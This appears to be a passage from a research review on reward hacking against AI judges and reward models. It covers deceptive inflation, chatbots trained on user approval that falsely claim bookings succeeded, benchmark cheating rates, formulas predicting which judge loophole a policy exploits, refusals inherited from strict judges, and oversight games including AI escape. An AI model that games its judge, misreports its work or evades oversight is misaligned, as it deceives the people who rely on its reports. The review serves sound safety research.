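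They looked for any case in which a training strategy could fail, so the human simulator is a possibility they couldn't rule out, not a prediction. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, addresses the same problem of distinguishing a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to.

### When looking good pays better than doing well

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically. The evaluator knows the true value of every outcome but sees only part of what happened, so it scores an agent's work by its expected value given what is visible. In one example, an assistant that installs software can hide error messages.

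In a made-up example, a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0. When the log shows no errors, the evaluator assigns a 90% probability that the installation worked and scores it 9. It scores an installation with a visible error 0. A careful assistant succeeds 70% of the time and leaves its errors visible, while a careless one succeeds half the time and hides its errors.

| Assistant | Average score | Average true value |
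|---|---|---|
| Careful, errors visible | 6.3 | 7 |
| Careless, errors hidden | 9 | 5 |

Training on these scores would favour the careless assistant, although the evaluator wants exactly the right thing.

Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this for cases where each situation always produces the same observation. If the agent that looks best to the evaluator is not the one that performs best, it must show at least one of two faults relative to the best performer. In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates its work by more than it overestimates the best performer's. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up some performance to stop the evaluator underestimating its work, for example by wasting effort on filling the log with true but unnecessary detail.

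An evaluator that knew exactly how the agent behaved, and reasoned perfectly from that, would be an exception, because its scores would be right on average. It would give the careless assistant's clean logs a 5, since only half of the installations with clean logs work. But training keeps changing how the agent behaves, so a judge's assumptions about what a clean log means can go out of date. They are most likely to be wrong about an agent that has just learned to hide its errors.

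### Judging the plan or judging the results

A judge can read a plan before anyone acts on it, or look at the results afterwards. Judging beforehand is safer in one respect, because people can reject a bad plan before it does any damage. But the judge then has to predict what the plan will do, and even a true and complete description of the plan may not be enough to predict that.

Wahi's later system, which improves prompts automatically, uses both kinds of judgement. A model first reads each proposed change and can reject it. If the model accepts the change, the system applies it, measures the pass rate on a set of cases and reverses the change if the rate has fallen. The paper's reason for measuring is that "no reading of a patch establishes how it will behave". In roughly 50 rounds, the system reversed six changes after measuring them, including one that had cut the pass rate from 88.9%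 to 33.3%.

A change to a prompt is easy to reverse, but if an agent's plan for a bridge is bad, the judge may not find out until the bridge has collapsed. Judging afterwards also works only for results that have appeared by then, so a repair that fails after ten years will look fine after one.

When a judge reads only the plan, an agent can raise its score by describing the plan more attractively. The agent can also gain by changing what the judge finds if the judge inspects results, and hiding a flaw may be easier than fixing it. This gives the agent a reason to manage appearances throughout the job, including after something has gone wrong, when people most need to know.

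The vault combines the weaknesses of both methods. Its judge evaluates a plan before it is carried out, so the judgement depends on a prediction. Because that prediction is of footage, the search favours plans that will make the footage look good, as it would if the judge watched the real recording afterwards.

### Agents trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what an agent learns when the person giving feedback sees only part of its work. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on ratings from users simulated by other language models, so the experiment also shows how model judges with limited information can fail.

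In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. Over a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as though there had been no error, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. Nothing was hidden from them, but they rated encouragement highly, so the chatbot learned to provide it. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, presumably because those tests rarely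 resembled conversations with the vulnerable users.

The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot more often discouraged users from booking instead. Discouragement is harder to recognise as a fault. A judge can check a claim of success against the tool's error message, but a chatbot that raises doubts about the weather in New York might be giving honest advice.

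The small models and artificial users limit how far these results apply to commercial chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it later withdrew, showed a related problem with real users, although user ratings were only one of several changes in the update. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic's models still flattered users regularly and sometimes confirmed their delusions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, its newer model, was substantially less sycophantic. Because these tests used finished models, they can't show how much of the flattery came from training on users' approval. Controlled training runs against model judges can address that kind of question more directly.

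### How often current agents cheat

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents engage in reward hacking. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
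| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, which suggests that making agents more capable does not have to make them cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 of them is about 55%, and at a rate of 4.1% the chance is about 98%.

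The figures also depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%, Gemini at 75% and Grok at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both tests place Opus far below the Grok and Gemini models, but neither gives a fixed rate that would carry over to other work.

These overall rates also don't separate misreporting from tampering. CheatBench's researchers had earlier noticed that an agent might misreport its work by using an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks whose shortcuts include skipping a required check and tampering with the functions that evaluate the result. A judge that reads only the final answer might miss both misreporting and tampering.

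Judges do better when they can see how the agent worked. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave programming agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the tests. A language-model judge detected the clear cases very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Developers can therefore prevent many of these errors by giving the judge a record of the agent's work that the agent can't edit, or a critic that points out what a report omits.

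Such a record is still a description, and a judge can misread it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' reasoning and actions. Because the model may miss some cases, the institute treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own transcript reviews, even though people confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported.

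Some misreporting may not count as cheating, because an agent can do a task honestly and still give the judge a report that makes the result look better than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, but OpenAI's safety report on the model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found it more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

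## How training finds and spreads a judge's errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first systematic measurement of reward hacking against a learned labeller. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. It compared about 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored its answers with both the large and small models. The large model's score served as the true value V, and the small model's score as the proxy J.

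J kept rising, while V rose and then fell. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero for the starting policy and grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from their starting values. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true value under best-of-N selection followed

V(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast selection pays off at first and β how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. V peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. A wider search would return an answer with a higher score and a lower true value. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on searches of up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

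If the reward model's errors had been independent and bell-shaped, V would have kept rising, as it did in the earlier table of plans. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed the policy's drift away from the answers the reward model had learned from. A rule such as "longer is better" may fail on unfamiliar answers. They also warned that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that are.

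They found no clean rule for how much extra preference data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and developers limit the policy's KL divergence to K, the gain in true value grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

so the tighter of the two limits sets the gain. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only about a quarter. Letting the policy drift further than the data supports adds risk and no gain. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

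This formula doesn't apply directly to a prompted language-model judge, which doesn't learn from a fixed set of comparisons, but the judge's scores can diverge from true value in the same way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, while those of a stronger reference panel rose much less and levelled off. Among the rubric criteria that the judge newly credited, the share that the panel considered wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

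### Exploited and inherited errors

When J and V diverge, the policy has reached some of the judge's errors, but the curves don't show which ones. A judge *has* an error if it would misjudge some output, even one that no policy ever produces. A policy *exploits* an error when it earns undeserved reward by learning to produce more of something the judge overrates. A policy *inherits* an error when it learns the judge's mistaken preference as a habit and carries it into new cases, where it may gain nothing from it.

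In the bridge example, a policy that learns to claim it has checked every figure is exploiting the judge. Suppose the judge also gives low scores to good summaries of reports on old iron bridges. If the policy starts declining to summarise such reports, it has learned the judge's bias without tricking anyone, and the city loses summaries it needed.

Many of a judge's errors go unexploited during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied models that check mathematical answers during training. One checker, which its developers had tuned for the job, was very accurate on a fixed test, but a policy trained against it learned to fool it, and the training run collapsed. The model it was tuned from was less accurate and failed many tests that used nonsense answers, yet the policy trained against that model did not exploit it. Accuracy on a fixed test therefore can't explain which judge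 a policy will exploit.

### Which error a policy exploits first

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two rates into a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

Exposure is the number of times per training step that the policy can expect to be rewarded for the pattern when training begins. It equals N × p × f, where N is the number of responses the policy writes in each step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Developers can measure p before training by sampling the policy, and f by showing the judge examples of the pattern.

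The table shows two of their runs, which used the same judge. At each step, the policy wrote 256 responses to mathematics problems. Each run involved two patterns.

| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims special authority for the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | exploited from step 60 |
| 1 | Asserts that a proof exists, without giving it | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | not exploited |
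| 2 | Asserts that a proof exists, without giving it | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | exploited from step 60 |
| 2 | Poses as a message from the system | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | not exploited |

In the first run, the policy collected more rewards by claiming authority than by offering an empty proof, because it claimed authority more than three times as often. A developer who tested only the judge would have expected trouble from the empty proof, which the judge accepted nine times in ten. In the second run, the policy posed as the system more often than it asserted a proof, but the judge usually rejected the fake message.

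The main experiment covered 14 patterns of this kind, none of which contains any mathematical work. Lyu and colleagues first measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 problems. They then briefly trained a small policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these shares rotated between runs so that a pattern the judge often accepted was sometimes common and sometimes rare. After recording the exposure scores, they trained the policy for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward. A hidden rule-based checker recorded whether the answers were right.

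The experiment consisted of 36 runs, three of which were controls without planted patterns. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. In five of the 12, that pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most nor the one the policy produced most.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began, which was after roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure. For an exposure of 3.33, this gives 84 steps, somewhat later than the 60 observed. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

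The false-positive rate alone still helps predict which patterns the policy will exploit. Given one pattern that the policy exploited and one that it didn't, the false-positive rate ranked the exploited one higher 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. The judge's overall accuracy did worse than chance, at 37.9%. Developers can therefore detect much of the danger by testing the judge on bad answers, but little of it from the accuracy figure they usually quote.

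Lyu and colleagues also trained policies against the two checkers in the puzzle. Tuning raised the checker's accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also made the checker accept two of the patterns more often, on 63% and 61% of problems, up from 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the tuned checker in all three runs and the untuned one in a single run, the only one in which a pattern's exposure passed 1.92.

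### Why exploitation began only on hard problems

In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 had no effect.

The likely reason lies in the update rule from the bridge example, which rewards a response for beating the average of its group. Suppose the policy writes eight responses and the judge accepts a share q of them. Each accepted response then has the advantage

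√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only one of the eight responses, that response has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of about 0.5. On a hard problem, a trick is often the only response that gets any reward, so the update strongly reinforces it. On an easy problem, honest answers are rewarded too, and a trick that the judge accepts less often than them becomes less common relative to them, on average. Lyu and colleagues' hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, which may explain part of the contrast.

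The first exploit may not last, because each answer is scored against its group's average. Once most answers in a group use the exploit, it no longer beats that average, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can spread. In four runs with two patterns, the one the judge accepted less often became dominant first, but the other had replaced it by step 300 in three of them. The false-positive rate can therefore determine which pattern dominates later in training even when it doesn't determine which one dominates first.

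Blocking the first exploit delays exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the researchers added a rule rejecting the pattern that had won before. The policy then exploited another pattern, starting 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

### Exploitation without planted patterns

The experiment is seriously limited because Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns. Without planting, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times too low. None of the three control runs led to exploitation. The study shows which trick a policy will exploit if it already produces several, but doesn't show that a policy would come to produce such tricks by itself. It also used only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, and looked only for patterns that researchers already knew.

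The policy makes other errors all the time, without anyone planting them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small models answer school mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. Each model judged its own answers without an answer key, and training made the accepted answers more likely. In the main experiment, the share of answers accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's scores did not inflate.

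The exposure formula explains the difference. Before training, 79% of the answers were wrong and the judge accepted 65% of those, so about half of the policy's answers were errors that earned a reward. Training then produced shorter, tidier answers with wrong arithmetic, which were more convincing and raised the judge's false-positive rate from 65% to 91%.

Zhou also points out that if a judge only accepts or rejects answers, the gap between its pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the models could write out their reasoning and solved about 84% of the problems, the gap was only 9 percentage points. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation begins where honest success is rare.

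*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines when hacking emerges, using a judge with known biases. The researchers gave outputs a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. Hacking emerged in six of eight settings. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the policy produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

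Policies also found a judge's bias sooner when the feature it favoured tended to appear in good answers. On one set of tasks, hacking began at step 116 for favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in failures. A policy learning a task also learns whatever accompanies success, which can make a harmless habit common enough to exploit.

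The direction of a judge's errors matters too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task where a program can compute each explanation's true quality. One checker gave credit for naming the features that settled a decision but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, naming eight features in a case where three mattered. Its score from the checker ended at 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

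Random errors only slowed learning. A checker that scored the decision but not the reasons gave almost every response full marks, so the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. A language-model judge did no harm in this experiment because its errors mostly left the ranking of explanations unchanged.

### Doubts that become refusals

All the errors above rewarded the policy for bad work. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied what happens when a judge wrongly rejects good work. In 814 training runs, two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or said that they didn't know. An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and admitting ignorance scored 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected score only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

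At normal settings, a typical judge accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained on its verdicts learned to answer everything. To teach the models caution, Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the cut-off was 98%.

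Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models, knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, that were not in its training questions. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model declined to answer 98% of the questions about the 187 other former states, but it still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had forgotten few of them.

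Yue and Vance tested whether those few verdicts were the cause by removing the judge. They copied one judge's rejections onto the training questions, set the verdicts on the 12 capitals by hand and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the share of unseen former-state capitals that each model then refused, averaged over two runs.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
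|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejections among 750 questions were enough to make Llama refuse most questions in a category. The effect doesn't require an extremely strict grader. With a more lenient one, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, changing 12 verdicts raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

The models exaggerated their judges' biases. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained on its verdicts refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones, so it came close to following a rule of refusing the first group and answering the second.

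### What carries over to new questions

A judge's mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary formula, with no pattern a model could notice. After models trained with this grader, it accepted 83 to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions, because they had memorised which ones it would accept. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36%, the rate expected by chance.

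Correct verdicts hardly spread to new questions either. Training with a grader that had the right answers improved only about one in a hundred of the model's answers to them. The model doesn't have the grader when it answers a new question, so it can use only its own confidence and whatever it has learned about questions of that kind.

A model can also apply what it has learned about the form of an answer to new questions. When a grader rewarded long wrong answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Wrong approvals, like wrong rejections, can therefore spread if they depend on a feature the model can recognise in the question or in its own answer.

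OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how an error in a reward signal spread in a commercial model. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal meant to encourage it also gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without the Nerdy instructions as in those written with them, although the signal didn't apply to responses written without them.

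The company had also reused outputs containing the creatures as training examples. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it also had the habit, although the Nerdy personality was never available in it. The policy first learned the habit by exploiting a quirk in the reward, and later training spread it to settings where the quirk did not reward it.

It is harder to notice that a model has stopped answering one category of question than that it keeps mentioning goblins. Yue and Vance compared models trained by strict judges with models whose correct answers had been rejected at random, matched so that both groups declined equally often. Per 100 new questions, the first group withheld 25.5 answers it knew and the second withheld 26.6. A developer who monitored accuracy and the overall refusal rate would have seen nothing wrong.

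### Why a jury didn't help

Using several judges does not always cancel out their errors. Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of five judges from different developers, set to accept 35% of answers, the same rate as the strict single judges. The vote was better than the individual judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 capitals, and the models trained with it refused 85% and 95% of the category.

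A vote removes errors that the judges make independently, but these judges tended to make the same errors. When one of the four judges rejected a correct answer to a question of this type, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. Strictness caused some of the wrong rejections, since a jury that accepts only 35% of answers has to reject many correct ones. A less strict jury would have rejected only two to four of the 12, but the researchers didn't train a model with it.

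Zhou found that the wrong answers one model had learned to produce also fooled judges from two other families. Even when all three judges had to agree, they accepted 55% of those answers, up from 44% before training. Adding judges did not correct their shared tendency to accept whatever looked plausible. Requiring a judge to commit to its own answer before using the policy's was much more effective, cutting the false-positive rate from 72% to about 1%.

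Yue and Vance also tried a grader with no facts of its own. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. They rewarded an answer if at least 20 of the samples agreed on it, and otherwise rewarded an admission of ignorance. On average this worked about as well as the answer key, and the models refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method suits tasks that aim to teach a model when to answer, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

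### From training runs to a planner

These studies support the claim that optimisation finds a judge's errors, but they also show that ordinary training finds only some of them, because it reinforces what the policy already does. An error that the policy almost never triggers can remain in the judge for a whole training run without doing any harm.

A trick's rarity protects a judge less against a planner than against training, because a planner needs to find the trick only once. Lyu and colleagues' unplanted policy produced one of the 14 patterns about once in 9,200 responses, or once every 36 training steps, which is too seldom for the policy to learn from. If the patterns appeared at the same rate in a planner's samples, a planner that sampled 10,000 answers would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of them.

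The exposure formula also assumes that the policy finds a trick by chance. A planner that understood its judge could work out what the judge overrates and produce it deliberately, so its past behaviour would be a poor guide to the risk. Gao and colleagues excluded this kind of manipulation from their curves, and none of the later experiments tested it. The policies in Lyu and colleagues' study, Zhou's main experiment and Yue and Vance's main runs had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

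The finding about hard problems is somewhat reassuring, because a planner that easily finds good plans has less to gain from bad ones. However, people would most want a powerful AI's help with problems that nobody can yet solve. For those problems, good plans would be rare and the judge would be least able to recognise them.

A planner that asks the judge about every plan doesn't generalise from earlier verdicts, so it only passes over the good plans that the judge underrates. But if developers have trained the policy that proposes the plans on the same judge, that policy could inherit the judge's errors and generalise them. Suppose the judge is slightly too doubtful about plans that leave a decision to the people affected. The policy could learn to stop proposing such plans, including ones the judge would have accepted. In Yue and Vance's work on short factual answers, Llama refused to answer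 62 to 95% of the questions about former-state capitals that its own strict judge would have marked correct. Nobody has yet shown that whole kinds of plan disappear in the same way.

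## Whether a more capable judge is harder to exploit

Most of the judges that policies have learned to exploit were small or cheap models, so an obvious remedy is a more capable judge. How much this would help depends on what makes a judge exploitable.

One hypothesis is that exploitation depends on the capability gap between the judge and the policy it judges. On this view, a policy exploits its judge when it can produce errors too subtle for the judge to catch. The other hypothesis is that exploitation depends on the judge's own accuracy, regardless of the policy. A judge that often scores fluent wrong answers as correct would then reward them as readily from a weak policy as from a strong one.

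The two hypotheses lead to different predictions when the judge and the policy improve together. Suppose developers use each generation of models to judge the next, and every generation improves by the same amount. The gap between judge and policy stays constant, so under the gap hypothesis there should be as much exploitation in the tenth generation as in the first. If the judge's accuracy is what matters, exploitation should decline with each generation, even though the judge is always weaker than the policy.

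Kenton and colleagues' finding that policies exploit a weakened judge sooner fits both hypotheses, because weakening a judge both lowers its accuracy and widens the gap. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers need pairs of models with similar gaps but different judges.

### Oversight as a contest between two models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. They use Elo ratings, the system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning. If G is the overseer's rating at the game and H is its opponent's, then

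P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower it wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers distinguish a model's skill at one game from its general ability, which they measure by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They assume that skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model can't play any better. The line can be steeper for one role than for the other. Suppose an overseer and its opponent start with equal skill, and both gain 400 points of general ability. If the overseer gains half a point of skill for each point of general ability and the opponent gains a full point, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the slopes are swapped, it rises to 76%.

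The researchers measured these slopes in four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more capable in general.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the one hidden enemy among the players | overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | overseer | 51.7% |
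| Backdoor Code | notice a fault hidden in a program | opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | overseer | 9.4% |

The estimates allow the overseer to work in steps, using each model it has overseen successfully to oversee a stronger one. Even so, the success rate for debate is barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

On this model, the gap in general ability matters, but if the task favours the overseer, the same gap becomes less dangerous as both models improve. Three of the four games favoured the overseer. In the fourth, smarter opponents won more often because more of the faults they wrote worked, not because they hid them better.

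Engels and colleagues instructed the models to play these roles but did not train them against each other. This matters because a policy might learn during training to exploit its judge, even if it is much weaker than the judge.

### Twelve pairings on school mathematics

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested the two hypotheses against each other by pairing two policies with eight judges. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and initially solved 33% and 61%, respectively, of 200 held-out school mathematics problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the solution's final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no".

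Wang trained 12 of the possible pairings for at least 150 steps. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. One judge with 3 billion parameters went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy at any stage, which is about the size of the sampling error. Accuracy fell sharply under the weakest judges, in one case to 2%.

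Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers to test whether these policies could improve in so few steps. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so its flat accuracy under the judges may have had another cause.

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then added them to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, accepted the answer. Most of the other accepted errors that Wang examined were also fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic slip. None relied on strange strings of symbols or extra length.

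Wang compared judges by how much each one's false-positive rate had risen, as a fraction of the rise that would have taken it to 100%. The judge with 3 billion parameters accepted about 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and 86% late in training, which is about four-fifths of the possible rise.

Wang measured a judge's accuracy as *a*, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The judge's lead over a policy that solves a share *s* of the problems is

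lead = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(s / (1 − s))

Before running most of the experiment, Wang picked two comparisons in which the judge with the larger lead was less accurate. If the size of the lead determines how quickly the policy learns to fool a judge, the policy should take at least as long to fool the less accurate judge as the more accurate one.

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's accuracy *a* | Steps to cover half the distance | Distance covered late in training |
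|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 82% |
| 1 | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 98% |
| 2 | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 65% |

In both comparisons, the policy fooled the judge with the larger lead sooner and more thoroughly than the other judge, which contradicts the gap hypothesis. Policy size also had little consistent effect. The two policies covered 37% and 41% of the distance against the 7-billion-parameter judge, and the larger policy covered less than the smaller one against the 3-billion-parameter judge.

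The evidence from all 12 pairings is less decisive. The depth of exploitation had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's accuracy (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with its lead (−0.80 to 0.34). Only the first correlation is clearly different from zero, but the difference between them is too uncertain for Wang to rule out the gap hypothesis. Accuracy and lead are hard to separate here because, with only two policies, *s* in the formula takes only two values, so for a given policy the lead rises and falls exactly with the judge's accuracy.

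The policies fooled larger judges less deeply within each model family, but size was a poor predictor across families. With the smaller policy, the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered 37% of the distance in the Qwen family, 67% in Llama and 85% in OLMo.

People worry about judges that are weaker than the policy, but in 11 of the 12 pairings the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the other pairing, a judge with 0.6 billion parameters scored the larger policy. The policy exploited this judge no sooner than it had exploited one with 1.5 billion parameters, and to about the same extent. But the smaller judge solved the problems nearly as well as the policy and came from a newer model family. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge had also ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, so the smaller one could hardly have done worse.

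### When only the policy grows, or both models do

Training larger policies against the same judge is another way to test the gap hypothesis. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* did this with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The larger policies gave better answers but exploited the judge no more than the smallest one did. With all three, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge got wrong rose by about 25 percentage points.

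Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) also trained policies of several sizes, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger reference judge. On science questions, the reference judge's scores rose and then fell. Late in training, they were 17 points below their peak for the policy with 8 billion parameters, 22 points for the one with 4 billion and 16 points for the one with 1.7 billion. The falls were smaller on medical questions, and neither set of questions showed a steady trend with policy size.

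These results cover a limited range of policies, all too weak to study a judge and plan how to deceive it. A policy's ability can also matter in simpler ways. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gave a judge known biases, one of which favoured a particular output structure. The policy could produce that structure only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other favoured features. Once the policy began to exploit the bias, its use of the structure also grew much more slowly than its use of the other features. A more capable policy would probably have exploited this judge faster.

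Zhou's experiments come closer to the case where both models improve together, because each model judged its own answers. Before training, models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters accepted 65%, 44% and 60% of their own wrong answers. After training, untrained copies of those models accepted 89%, 93% and 89% of the trained models' wrong answers. Exploitation was about equally severe at every size, as the gap hypothesis predicts. However, the 14-billion-parameter model started with a higher false-positive rate than the 8-billion-parameter one, so the larger judge was not clearly better. Accuracy was also low at every size, which left many wrong answers for the judges to accept.

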